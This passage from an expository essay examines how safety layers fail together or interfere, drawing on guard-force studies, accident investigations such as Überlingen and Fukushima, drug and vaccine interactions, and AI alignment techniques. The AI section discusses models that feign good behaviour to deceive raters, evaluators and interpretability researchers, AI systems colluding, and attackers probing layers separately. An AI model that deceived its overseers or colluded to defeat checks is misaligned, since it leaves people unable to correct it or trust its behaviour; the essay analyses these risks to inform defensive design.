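In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) agreed that guards are not like duplicate machine parts, but replied that Sagan had only proved the need to think carefully about the size of a guard force. Sagan's argument does not show that more guards would fail to help, and Bunn notes that Sagan acknowledges this.

The result depends heavily on how quickly shirking grows. In Sagan's model, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so it falls to zero with six guards. Bunn thought it more plausible that each added guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by some fraction, such as 0.85 or 0.95. He also considered a large site where one guard can do very little, but each guard becomes more effective as the force grows to ten. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds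 under each assumption, if the guards succeed or fail independently.

| Effect of each added guard on every guard's effectiveness | 1 guard | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 15 points (Sagan) | 75% | 84% | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Multiply by 0.85 | 75% | 87% | 92% | 91% | 85% |
| Multiply by 0.95 | 75% | 92% | 98% | 99% | over 99% |
| Start at 10% and multiply by 1.2 | 10% | 23% | 53% | 82% | over 99% |

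If a site has four guards, adding two more is disastrous under Sagan's assumption, makes almost no difference under the next, and helps a great deal under the last. Bunn knew of no public data that would show which assumption is closest to the truth, but he thought the many sites with large guard forces were evidence against a collapse at six guards.

He gave reasons to expect change in both directions. A site that expands its force in a hurry may overwork its guards, shorten their training or check their backgrounds less carefully, and interviews suggested that some US nuclear plants had done so after 2001. On the other hand, some guards told interviewers that they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might persuade them to stay. A larger force can also limit the damage a traitor does by putting two people on every critical task. A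 single traitor could decide a fight between five guards and three attackers, but probably not if there were twenty guards.

Bunn also questioned whether "effectiveness" means much without a specified threat. A guard force that easily defeats three attackers may lose to ten. US regulators therefore define the attack that each type of site must be able to defeat. Sites test themselves with mock attackers and equipment similar to laser tag, and Bunn proposed using these exercises to measure how performance changes with the size of the guard force. The exercises would probably understate shirking, because the guards know when they are being tested.

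### A simulation of Sagan's hypotheses

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built a computer simulation of Sagan's three routes. In the model, security equals the number of guards multiplied by their effectiveness, divided by the guard power the site needs. An earlier conference version, which gives the equations and starting values, begins with eight guards at a site that needs ten, so security is at 80% of its target. People notice the shortfall after about six months, and managers hire in proportion to it until they close the gap or reach their budget limit. With no other effects in the model, security rises to the target.

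He then added infiltration by terrorists, to represent common-mode failure. In his model, managers can properly supervise only ten guards, and infiltration becomes much easier beyond that number. The assumed rate is 0.1% in a force of 11 and 1% in a force of 12, and each infiltrator greatly strengthens the terrorists. By his equations, a site with 11 guards needs about 11.1, but a site with 12 needs 22. As the force grew, security therefore improved at first, then fell before it reached the target. Managers responded by hiring more guards, which made infiltration worse, until they reached their budget limit.

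For shirking, Ghaffarzadegan assumed that each guard's effectiveness drops to 70% when the force is 20% above its normal size, and to a minimum of 55% when the force is twice its normal size. The slightly enlarged force is therefore weaker than the normal one (1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84), while the doubled force is a little stronger (2 × 0.55 = 1.1). Shirking alone wasted guards but did not make the policy backfire. Combined with infiltration, it made security fall further.

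Overcompensation alone did not make the system backfire. In the model, managers open new risky facilities when security seems adequate and cut back when they see a shortfall. In one run, cutting back reduced the effect of infiltration. Over a longer period, though, managers kept expanding until the system had no margin left, and infiltration could then send it into decline even if the terrorists had been weak at the start. When Ghaffarzadegan let supervision grow along with the guard force, security recovered to near its target.

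The simulation supports two of Sagan's hypotheses only by showing that plausible-looking assumptions can produce the effects he described. Ghaffarzadegan had no field data, and the backfire depends heavily on the tenfold jump in infiltration between 11 guards and 12. The overcompensation result depends on managers noticing a shortfall within months. If Rasmussen is right, people behind several defences may see no shortfall until an attack succeeds, so they would have no reason to cut back.

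### The argument applied to AI

Bianchi and colleagues applied Perrow's two properties to AI in 2023. They considered AI models already highly complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems connected one model to another. They expected this to change, and agents that run commands and judges that read other models' output now provide such links. They also added two properties. AI is easily available, so failures can begin in many places, and it is incomplete, so it works only up to a certain level of accuracy and may fail on unfamiliar inputs.

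Two examples from Bianchi and colleagues complicate the claim that more parts mean more danger. Early translation programs worked in separate steps, and checks between the steps could stop an error from spreading. Replacing the steps with a single neural network removed those checks. For a car controlled through a language model, Bianchi and colleagues suggest a screen that asks the user to confirm each operation. The screen adds a part but loosens the coupling, because it gives the user time to intervene. Their paper is a short viewpoint without measurements, so it offers a way to classify AI systems but no estimate of how often accidents will happen. The "safety polypharmacy" hypothesis, which likens stacked AI safeguards to taking many medicines at once, also hasn't been tested directly, as its proponents acknowledge.

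Dung and Mai examined shared failure in more detail. They chose seven techniques for making AI models behave safely and seven conditions under which such techniques might fail, then judged each of the 49 combinations by reasoning from published research. Besides training on human feedback, the techniques are:

- AI feedback, in which another model judges the answers according to written rules;
- weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model;
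- debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge;
- representation engineering, which finds and alters patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty;
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals;
- iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and developers use the combined results to train a stronger one.

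"Yes" in the table means that Dung and Mai thought the technique might fail under that condition.

| Technique | Developers won't pay its cost | AI becomes very capable or improves suddenly | Models learn early to feign good behaviour | AI systems collude | Narrow bad training spreads to other behaviour | Checking work is as hard as doing it | Safety training has dangerous effects in new situations |
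|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

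The three techniques that are easiest to adopt have almost the same weaknesses, and the rows for AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are identical. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest weaknesses apart from cost, but they are also the techniques developers are least likely to pay for. A company that chooses layers by cost would therefore tend to choose ones that fail together. Dung and Mai suggest combining debate with representation engineering, since on paper the two together prevent almost all the listed failures. Only dangerous effects in new situations would clearly remain.

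Some of the entries don't support that suggestion. Representation engineering has a "no" for collusion because it doesn't involve a second AI system that could collude, so it would not necessarily stop two debaters from colluding. Costs don't cancel either, because a developer who uses both techniques must pay for both. The table can help identify shared failures, but it cannot show whether one technique would interfere with another. Dung and Mai say that researchers still need to find out whether debate is compatible with current training methods.

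The entries are also uncertain. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and ran no experiments. Their text describes iterated amplification as possibly open to deception and collusion, although the table has "no" for both. It also counts growing capability as a weakness of Scientist AI, although the table leaves this unclear. A "yes" means only that the chance of failure is non-negligible, so nobody can calculate a correlation from the table. Because the analysis covers ways of building and training models, it leaves out the safeguards that developers place around them.

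### Opponents who choose when layers fail

Safety layers with nothing in common can still fail together if someone deliberately defeats each one. A burglar can bribe the watchman and cut the alarm wire on the same night. Bunn similarly argues that nuclear sites are harder to protect against intelligent people than against natural hazards, because an attacker may think of a plan that the designers did not.

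Suppose a randomly chosen trick has a 1% chance of getting past each of two unrelated layers, so it gets past both about once in 10,000 attempts. An attacker who can test the layers separately needs about 100 attempts to find a trick that beats one layer and another 100 to beat the other. If the two tricks work together, the attacker succeeds after about 200 attempts instead of 10,000. This is a reason to make failed attempts visible as well as to add layers, since a defender who notices the first few can respond before the attacker finishes.

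In Dung and Mai's third condition, the opponent would be the AI model itself. A model that pretended to behave well might deceive human raters, an AI evaluator and researchers studying its internal patterns, even though they use quite different methods. Measuring how often these methods miss the same ordinary errors would not show how they perform against a model trying to defeat all of them.

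## Accident investigations in which a safeguard caused or worsened the accident

Perrow and Sagan gave reasons to expect that safeguards can cause accidents, and investigators can sometimes show that one did. In each of the five cases below, a safety or security measure helped cause the harm or made it worse. A single safeguard caused the damage at the Fermi 1 reactor and in the CrowdStrike computer outage, while two safeguards interfered with each other at Überlingen and Fukushima Daiichi. The locked cockpit door on Germanwings flight 9525 is harder to classify, so it comes last.

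### Fermi 1, 1966

Liquid sodium cooled the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan, entering a chamber at the bottom of the vessel and flowing up through the fuel. As the design neared completion, someone pointed out that if the core melted, metal panels in this chamber might funnel the molten fuel into one place, where the chain reaction could restart. The designers therefore added a cone-shaped guide to spread the fuel out (Lochbaum 2016, *Nuclear Plant Accidents*). The guide was steel, and according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof*, the builders covered it with zirconium plates because zirconium has a higher melting point. The six plates were each about a millimetre thick and held down by three screws.

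In June 1966, temperature sensors showed that the sodium leaving one fuel element was 20 to 25% hotter than the sodium leaving the others. In August the difference reached 40 to 47%. The staff thought the sensors might be faulty, so they moved four fuel elements to new positions to check. They restarted the reactor on 4 October. The next afternoon some temperatures were still too high, and the control rods, which slow the chain reaction, were further out of the core than expected. At 3:09 pm radiation alarms went off and dampers automatically closed the ventilation ducts. The operators shut the reactor down. Two fuel elements had partly melted.

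Engineers took almost a year to find a piece of metal in the chamber below the core, and four more months to identify it as one of the zirconium plates (Costello, 1968, *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant*). They removed the plate in March 1968. Costello described circular marks on it, which suggested that the sodium had pressed it against the holes that led to the fuel. In April, Costello reported that experiments had "reasonably confirmed" that the plate could have blocked enough coolant to melt both elements. But in November workers found a second loose plate, flatter than the first, and Costello (1969) considered it more likely to have caused the blockage. The engineers could therefore be more confident that a plate had blocked the coolant than about which plate it was.

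The operators removed the remaining plates. In December 1969, the chairman of a safety committee that reviewed the reactor wrote that it could resume operation without undue risk (Hanauer, 1969). Touran (2022) describes a planned computer system that would check the reactor every five seconds for unexpected changes in power, flow and temperature. He adds that most later reactors of this kind have coolant inlets with holes in the sides, which a loose piece of metal cannot easily cover.

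The plates were meant to make a core meltdown less dangerous, but they added a hazard by blocking the coolant when no meltdown had occurred and no other safeguard was involved. Lochbaum argues that the designers could have avoided the accident by asking what would happen if a plate came loose. The temperature sensors gave the staff another chance to prevent it about four months before the fuel melted.

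### CrowdStrike, 2024

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's Falcon, software that detects attacks on computers, sent more than 8 million Windows computers into a loop of crashes and restarts, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Falcon's sensor, the program that watches each computer, runs in the core of the operating system, where it can observe other programs but where an error can also stop the whole computer.

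CrowdStrike regularly sends the sensor small files that describe suspicious behaviour. The sensor's Content Interpreter compares these descriptions with what is happening on the computer, as SC Media UK explains. A separate program, the Content Validator, checks each file before CrowdStrike releases it.

CrowdStrike published its account of the failure, *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), on 6 August. Earlier that year it had introduced a new type of description with 21 fields. The Validator worked with all 21, but the Interpreter received only 20 values to compare them with (Vumetric's *CrowdStrike Reveals Root Cause of Global System Outages*, 2024). Early tests missed the mismatch because they used a wildcard, which matches any value, in the last field, so the Interpreter did not have to read the missing value (summarised in This Week Health's *CrowdStrike Publishes Technical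 Root Cause Analysis of Faulty Falcon Update*, 2024). The file of 19 July required a specific value in that field. The Interpreter tried to read the missing value from beyond the end of its list, and Windows crashed. When a computer restarted, it loaded the same file and crashed again.

On 25 July CrowdStrike added a check that stops the Interpreter from reading past the end of the list. It also began verifying the number of fields when it builds the sensor, and releasing new files in stages. By 29 July about 99% of the sensors were online again, and CrowdStrike says the number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

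Falcon added a hazard because it could crash a computer that had no other safeguard. Two of CrowdStrike's internal checks also missed the same fault. The Validator accepted a 21st field that the sensor could not fill, and the tests never used that field in a way that would have exposed the problem.

The outage also shows a limit of the earlier calculation, which gave each layer a fixed yearly chance of causing an accident. A crash every few years might be acceptable on one computer if the software protects it from attackers. But this error reached millions of computers at once, so a hospital could not switch to a spare machine that ran the same software. Releasing files in stages limits how many computers an error can reach before someone notices it, though it does not make errors less likely.

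### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 passenger aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died, according to the German investigators' report (BFU, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004).

Two safeguards should have kept the aircraft apart. An air traffic controller on the ground directs crews so that their aircraft stay a safe distance apart. If that fails, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) gives instructions in the cockpit. The TCAS units on the two aircraft exchange radio signals so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

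The controller, who worked for the Swiss company Skyguide, had no main telephone line that night, and until two minutes before the collision he was trying to reach another airport on the reserve line. The system that warns controllers of possible collisions was also out of service, which raised the required horizontal distance between aircraft from five nautical miles to seven. He should therefore have acted at least 90 seconds before the collision. AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008) reports that he gave his first instruction 44 seconds before it. The BFU also found that Skyguide's managers had for years tolerated a single controller working at quiet times of night while a colleague rested (Aviation Safety Network).

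The Tupolev and the 757 were both at 36,000 feet. The controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and seconds later their collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issued an instruction to climb. One crew member pointed out the "climb" instruction, and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. They kept descending. The 757's crew also descended, following their own TCAS. The controller did not know what instructions TCAS had given either crew, and he repeated his own. According to Flight International, about 30 seconds before the collision he also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was ahead and to the right, when it was to the left. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet.

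The table uses these altitudes to estimate roughly what would have happened with only one of the two safeguards. It assumes that if the Tupolev's crew had heard only the controller, the plane would have descended just as it did. It also assumes that crews who heard only TCAS would have climbed or descended for half a minute at 1,500 feet a minute, the usual rate for a first TCAS instruction.

| Instructions given | Boeing 757 | Tupolev | Vertical distance |
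|---|---|---|---|
| None | stays at 36,000 feet | stays at 36,000 feet | none |
| Controller only | stays at 36,000 feet | descends to 34,890 feet | about 1,100 feet |
| TCAS only | descends 750 feet | climbs 750 feet | about 1,500 feet |
| Both, as happened | descends to 34,890 feet | descends to 34,890 feet | none |

Normal vertical separation was 1,000 feet, so either safeguard alone would probably have prevented the collision, even at that late stage. Together they gave less protection than one would have, which is the most serious form of interference.

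The Tupolev's crew had no clear international rule for what to do when TCAS and the controller disagreed. US regulations told pilots to obey TCAS, but those of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) did not address the question, according to Albright (2012) in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the BFU blamed this ambiguity for differences between the rules of national regulators and equipment makers. A near miss in Japan had already shown the danger in January 2001, when a trainee controller gave an instruction that conflicted with TCAS. By Albright's account, two airliners carrying 677 people missed each other by 35 feet, after the pilots saw each other in time.

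After the collision, the BFU concluded that crews must always obey TCAS at once and then tell the controller, and ICAO later adopted this rule. Skyguide accepted the criticism of its training and safety management. In June 2011, however, one of two crews near Bern broke the rule by obeying TCAS at first and then following the controller instead. The aircraft came within 50 feet of each other vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally, according to Swiss findings that Squawk7777 (2013) copied to a pilots' forum.

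### Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1, 2011

Unit 1 of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had two isolation condensers, which could cool the reactor without pumps. Steam from the reactor passed through pipes in a tank of water, condensed, and flowed back into the reactor. Such a tank lasts eight hours before someone must refill it, according to the American Nuclear Society.

These pipes ran outside the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. If one broke, the reactor could lose water and radioactive steam could escape. A second safeguard, the isolation logic, therefore closed valves on the pipes whenever its sensors detected a break. The designers also made it close the valves if it lost power and could no longer detect a break.

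On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Soon afterwards the control room received an alarm for a broken steam pipe. TEPCO, which ran the plant, thinks this was a false alarm that fail-safe equipment produced when it lost power. The condensers started automatically at 14:52. The operators closed them at about 15:03 because the reactor was cooling too quickly, and then ran one condenser from time to time. About half an hour later a tsunami flooded the plant, which lost both its alternating-current (AC) and direct-current (DC) power. TEPCO (2011) found that the loss of DC power triggered the isolation logic, which sent a signal to close the condensers' valves.

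It remains uncertain how far the valves closed. Each condenser had two valves outside the containment and two inside. The inner ones had AC motors, so they could move only until AC power failed. At 18:18, after some DC power had returned, indicator lamps showed that the two outer valves of one condenser were closed. The operators opened them and saw steam, a sign that the condenser was working. The steam then stopped, which made them suspect the inner valves were closed. At 18:25 they closed one of the outer valves again.

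TEPCO concluded in November 2011 that the inner valves had not closed completely, but could not say how far open they were. The Science Council of Japan (2017) later estimated that the valves were almost completely closed and that the condenser had not worked since the flood. These conclusions are compatible because a slightly open valve may let some steam through without cooling the reactor much.

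This is another case of interference, in which the safeguard against leaks shut off a safeguard against overheating. The valves needed to be closed if a pipe broke but open if the reactor lost its other cooling. Neither position was safe in every accident, although designers often call a valve "fail-safe" if it moves to a chosen position when power fails. The flood worsened the conflict by cutting power to the isolation logic and other cooling equipment at the same time.

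However, the isolation logic may not have been decisive. The operators had probably closed one of the outer valves themselves shortly before the tsunami, and they would have needed DC power to reopen it. Even with its valves open, the condenser would have cooled the reactor for only hours unless someone refilled the tank. The Science Council of Japan still lists the condenser's operation among the factors that could have prevented a severe accident at Unit 1.

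Unit 1 never ran again, so nobody had to redesign its valves. In 2013 Japan began requiring nuclear plants to keep additional power supplies, including mobile ones. These supplies make a loss of control power less likely, but designers must still choose whether a valve should open or close if that power fails.

### Germanwings 9525, 2015

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors that hijackers could not force open (DW, *Germanwings crash*). On the Airbus A320, cabin crew could enter an emergency code on a keypad if the pilots lost consciousness. A pilot inside could block the code with a switch, because a hijacker might have forced someone to reveal it.

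On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit at 9:30:24. Twenty-nine seconds later the co-pilot, now alone, set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The French accident investigators' *D-AIPX Final Report Presentation* (BEA, 2016) gives the rest of the timeline. The co-pilot did not answer a controller's call at 9:33:47. At 9:34:31 someone pressed the buzzer to ask for access to the cockpit. Knocking on the door began a minute later and continued for three and a half minutes. At about 9:41 the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

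The BEA acknowledged that the cockpit door had contributed to the Germanwings crash, but it recommended no change because it considered attacks from outside the cockpit the greater danger (FlightGlobal). It thought no door could protect against both an attacker in the cabin and one in the cockpit. It also did not recommend that two people always be in the cockpit, although the European aviation safety agency did and many airlines had adopted the practice (Euronews, *Germanwings crash BEA calls for less medical secrecy for pilots*, 2016). Its 11 recommendations dealt mainly with mental health. Private doctors knew that the co-pilot was seriously ill but did not tell the authorities, and he hid his illness because he feared losing his licence (Flying, *Germanwings Final Report Released*).

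The accident is best classed as interference, like Überlingen and Fukushima, because the door did its harm by disabling another safeguard, the second pilot. Airlines use two pilots partly so that one can take over if the other falls ill or makes a dangerous mistake. The captain could have re-entered the cockpit more than six minutes before the crash if the lock had not left him unable to do anything once he had stepped outside. The value of a second pilot therefore depended on whether the door was there. There is also a case for calling the door an added hazard, because it let any pilot who was alone in the cockpit keep everyone else out, but it differed from a plate at Fermi 1, which could block the coolant by itself.

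The captain would have had a better chance of stopping the co-pilot inside the cockpit than he had outside the locked door. He might still have failed, since a second pilot is meant to catch mistakes, and he would have had to overpower a colleague who wanted to crash or talk him out of it.

The remedy depends on the classification. If the cockpit door were simply an added hazard, an airline would have to make it easier to open, which would also help hijackers. Because the problem is interference, an airline can keep the door and restore the safeguard it disables by having a flight attendant sit in the cockpit when one pilot leaves and let that pilot back in.

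### The accidents that did not happen

At Fermi 1, engineers could recover the loose plates and test how one might block the coolant, and at Überlingen, investigators could match the crew's words to the aircraft's movements second by second. But some investigators were less independent than others. TEPCO and CrowdStrike examined failures for which they might have to pay damages. CrowdStrike hired two outside firms, but its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) describes their task as reviewing its software and release process, not writing a separate account of the outage.

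Like the drilling reports that Busby and Hughes read, these investigations leave out the occasions when a safeguard worked. Reports on near misses help a little, since only one of the three conflicts between TCAS and a controller described above ended in a collision. But the other two, over Japan and near Bern, attracted attention because the aircraft came so close, and similar conflicts in which the aircraft stayed farther apart were less likely to be noticed.

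Judging a safeguard also requires knowing how much harm it has prevented. The plates at Fermi 1 prevented none, because the full core meltdown they were meant to make less dangerous never occurred while they were in place. During that time, they caused one partial meltdown. Lochbaum treats the decision to run the reactor without the plates as a strong sign that it had never needed them.

That the plates caused one accident and prevented none is weak evidence against them, because the reactor had been running above its lowest test power for only nine months when the fuel melted. The full meltdown that the plates were meant for was too rare to expect in that time. Suppose the yearly chance of a full meltdown was 1 in 10,000, and the yearly chance that a plate would come loose and cause a partial one was 1 in 100. The plates would then have been worth having only if the harm they prevented in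 a full meltdown was at least a hundred times the harm of a partial one. The designers needed estimates of both chances, which nine months of operation could not provide.

The attacks of 11 September killed nearly 3,000 people, about twenty times as many as the Germanwings crash. If secure cockpit doors prevented one attack on that scale, they would save lives overall even if they also made nineteen crashes like Germanwings possible. This supports the BEA's decision to leave the door unchanged, but it does not show that the doors have prevented any attack. If hijackers gave up their plans because of the doors, there was no accident to investigate, and stricter passenger screening may have stopped some of the same people.

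## Immunity and drug treatment: laboratory and clinical evidence

Medical researchers can give a treatment to one group and withhold it from another, so unlike accident investigators, they can count the times a safeguard worked as well as the times it failed. They have found interactions involving cancer drugs, vaccines and antibiotics, some strong enough to make a protective measure harmful.

These cases can suggest mechanisms to look for in engineered systems, including AI systems, but not how large the effects would be. Their size depends on details such as how fast a virus multiplies or how long a drug stays in the blood, which have no equivalent in software.

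### Two brakes on the immune system

The body has its own layers of defence. Skin, mucus and stomach acid keep most microbes out. If one gets in, the innate immune response attacks it within hours, using cells that recognise features common to many microbes. The adaptive response takes days to develop the first time, but it targets the particular microbe and leaves a memory of it. Its B cells make antibodies, proteins that stick to the microbe, and some of its T cells kill infected cells. Innate cells show pieces of the microbe to T cells, so the adaptive response partly depends on the innate one, whereas the IAEA recommends that the layers of defence in nuclear plants be independent.

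An immune response can damage the body it protects, so T cells carry proteins that act as brakes, including CTLA-4 and PD-1. According to *Retrospective Side Effect Profiling of the Metastatic Melanoma Combination Therapy Ipilimumab-Nivolumab*, CTLA-4 acts early, while a T cell is becoming active, and PD-1 acts later, mainly in tissues and tumours. These brakes can also stop T cells from attacking a cancer, so doctors treat melanoma, a skin cancer, with ipilimumab, which blocks CTLA-4, and nivolumab, which blocks PD-1. Because each drug disables a safeguard, its side effects give a rough idea of what that safeguard was preventing.

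The CheckMate 067 trial randomly assigned 945 patients with advanced melanoma to ipilimumab, nivolumab or both. The table combines early results from *Advances in Cancer Immunotherapy in Solid Tumors* with later side-effect figures from *Current landscape and future of dual anti-CTLA4 and PD-1/PD-L1 blockade immunotherapy*. The fourth column shows the results expected if the drugs acted independently.

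| Outcome | Ipilimumab | Nivolumab | Both, if independent | Both, as observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour responded | 19% | 44% | 55% | 58% |
| Severe side effects, early report | 27% | 16% | 39% | 55% |
| Severe side effects, later report | 28% | 21% | 43% | 59% |

In the last row, 72% of patients would avoid severe side effects from ipilimumab alone and 79% from nivolumab alone. If the two drugs' side effects were independent, 57% would avoid both (0.72 × 0.79), leaving 43% with severe side effects. In the trial, 59% had them, but tumour responses were close to the independence prediction.

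Differences between patients cannot explain the excess. If the same people were sensitive to both drugs, fewer than 43% would have severe side effects on the combination. Even if nobody was sensitive to both, the rate could reach only 49%, the sum of the two drugs' separate rates. The observed rate was 10 points higher, which suggests that some patients had severe side effects on the combination that neither drug would have caused alone. With about 315 patients in each group, however, the true excess over the sum could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 19 points.

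The likely reason is that each brake partly makes up for the loss of the other. If patients with both brakes intact would have had none of these side effects, the PD-1 brake protects 21% of patients when CTLA-4 is working and 31% when ipilimumab has blocked it. Similarly, a developer who switches off one AI guard to measure its contribution may underestimate it, because another guard partly makes up for its loss.

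The two groups in the trial received different doses of nivolumab, which complicates the comparison. Patients on both drugs began with 1 mg per kilogram of body weight every three weeks, while those on nivolumab alone received 3 mg per kilogram every two weeks (*Nivolumab plus ipilimumab in metastatic melanoma*). If side effects increase with dose, the combination should have caused fewer of them than it would at equal doses, so the interaction may be larger than it appears in the table.

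Other trials of these drugs found smaller differences. In CheckMate-032, severe side effects affected 26.9% of patients on nivolumab alone, 30.8% of those who also received a low dose of ipilimumab, and 39.1% of those who received more ipilimumab and less nivolumab (*The bladder cancer immune micro-environment in the context of response* lists the results). In a lung-cancer trial, *Nivolumab Plus Ipilimumab vs Nivolumab for Previously Treated Patients*, the rates were 33.3% with nivolumab alone and 39.5% with both drugs. Neither trial had a group on ipilimumab alone, so nobody can calculate the rate to expect if the two drugs caused side effects independently. But if the effect of adding one drug to another varies this much between groups of cancer patients, a software developer cannot use the melanoma figures to predict what two guards will do together.

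### A dengue vaccine that can act like a first infection

Dengue is a mosquito-borne disease caused by four related types of virus. Infection with one type usually gives lasting protection against that type but only brief protection against the others. Antibodies from the first infection may later attach to a second type without disabling it. Some immune cells take in antibody-coated particles, and dengue virus can multiply inside those cells, so the antibodies help the virus infect them. This process, called antibody-dependent enhancement, is the leading explanation for why a second dengue infection is more often severe than the first.

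Dengvaxia, a vaccine against all four types, appears to have created the same problem. In 2018 Sridhar and colleagues reanalysed its trials, separating children who had already had dengue from those who had not. *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees* reports their results for children aged 9 to 16 over five years. The table converts these results to risks relative to unvaccinated children who had never had dengue.

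| Earlier dengue infection? | Hospital admission, unvaccinated | Hospital admission, vaccinated | Severe dengue, unvaccinated | Severe dengue, vaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1.00 | 1.44 | 1.00 | 2.32 |
| Yes | 1.72 | 0.34 | 2.76 | 0.44 |

The vaccine cut hospital admissions by 80% among children who had already had dengue, but admissions were 44% higher among vaccinated children who had not. Vaccination raised the second group's risk most of the way to that of unvaccinated children who had been infected before. This fits the explanation in *Dengue Vaccine* (2021), the recommendations of a US advisory committee on immunisation. The committee thought the vaccine most likely acted as a silent first infection, so the child's first real infection behaved like a second one.

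The evidence of harm in this age group is uncertain because few of the children had never had dengue. The committee gives relative risks of 1.41 for hospital admission (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 2.68) and 2.44 for severe dengue (0.47 to 12.56). Both intervals include 1, which would mean no effect. A later study in Cebu, in the Philippines, followed children who had received one dose. Among those with no earlier infection, 17 of 182 vaccinated children and 9 of 138 unvaccinated children developed confirmed dengue within three years. *Effect of single-dose, live, attenuated dengue vaccine in children* reports a hazard ratio (the rate in the vaccinated group divided by the rate in the unvaccinated group) of 1.42, with an interval of 0.63 to 3.19. This also suggests harm, but it is no more conclusive because the interval again includes 1.

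The harm also took time to appear. For vaccinated children with no earlier infection, the committee reports a hazard ratio for hospital admission of 0.77 in the first two years, 2.64 in the third and 1.68 in the fourth. The confidence intervals are wide, but a trial that stopped after two years would have shown no sign of harm. By 2016, *The Long-Term Safety, Public Health Impact, and Cost-Effectiveness of Routine Vaccination* had used mathematical models to predict more hospital admissions among vaccinated people with no earlier infection in places where dengue was uncommon or moderately common.

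Dengvaxia could still prevent more illness than it caused. About 830,000 children in the Philippines received it. The Philippine analysis assumed that 15% of them had never had dengue, and estimated that the vaccine prevented about 18 hospital admissions, and about 10 severe cases, for each one it caused. With the relative risks in the table and equal exposure to mosquitoes, admissions would rise overall only if more than about 76% of the vaccinated children had never had dengue.

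But an overall benefit does not justify vaccinating a child whom the vaccine is likely to harm. In 2018 the World Health Organization advised countries that used Dengvaxia to test people for past dengue infection first. In 2021 the US committee recommended the vaccine only for children aged 9 to 16 who had laboratory evidence of past infection and lived where dengue was common. The blood test is a further safety layer, and the committee's main concern became children whom it wrongly identified as having had dengue, since that error would make them eligible for the vaccine.

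The reversal does not seem to be inherent in dengue vaccines. *Efficacy, Immunogenicity, Safety, and Evidence Independence of CYD-TDV and TAK-003 Dengue Vaccines* reports that the newer vaccine, TAK-003, gave 91.4% protection against hospital admission in people with an earlier infection and 88.1% in people without one. Dengue is therefore a reason to check whether a safeguard affects some groups differently, but not to assume that it does. An AI guard could likewise reduce harm on average while increasing it for some users, and only separate results for those users would show this. Antibody-dependent enhancement has no obvious counterpart in software, because a filter that only partly recognises an attack will usually just let it through, whereas an antibody that fits a virus imperfectly can carry it into a cell.

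### Marek's disease and vaccines that do not stop transmission

Dengvaxia could harm the person who received it, but a vaccine can also protect the recipient while putting others at risk, as experiments on chickens with Marek's disease have shown. The virus spreads in dust from infected birds' feathers. Farmers have vaccinated against the disease since 1970, but the vaccines are "leaky", meaning vaccinated birds can still catch the virus and pass it on. The virus became much more lethal over the second half of the twentieth century, and some strains now kill every unvaccinated bird they infect.

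A strain that kills its host quickly has little time to spread, which should limit how common it becomes. A vaccine that keeps the host alive without stopping the infection removes that limit. Read, Baigent and colleagues tested this idea with five strains in *Imperfect Vaccination Can Enhance the Transmission of Highly Virulent Pathogens* (2015). They divided 200 chicks into ten groups of 20 and vaccinated half the groups at one day old. Eight days later, they infected one vaccinated and one unvaccinated group with each strain. The mildest strain killed 60% of the unvaccinated birds over two months, while the two most lethal killed all of them within ten days.

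Vaccinated birds shed less virus at any given time than unvaccinated birds infected with the same strain, but they lived longer. For the most lethal strain, longer survival far outweighed the lower daily shedding, and the total virus shed rose by several orders of magnitude. As a hypothetical example, if an unvaccinated bird sheds 100 units of virus a day and dies after one day of shedding, while a vaccinated bird sheds 10 units a day for 50 days, the vaccine cuts daily shedding by 90% but increases the total fivefold.

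To see whether the extra virus infected other birds, Read and colleagues put ten infected birds in an enclosure with ten healthy, unvaccinated ones. With either of the two most lethal strains, unvaccinated infected birds died before they could infect any companions. When the infected birds had been vaccinated, every companion caught the virus and died. A third, slightly less lethal strain spread from both vaccinated and unvaccinated birds, but vaccinating the infected birds made it spread a median of nine days sooner.

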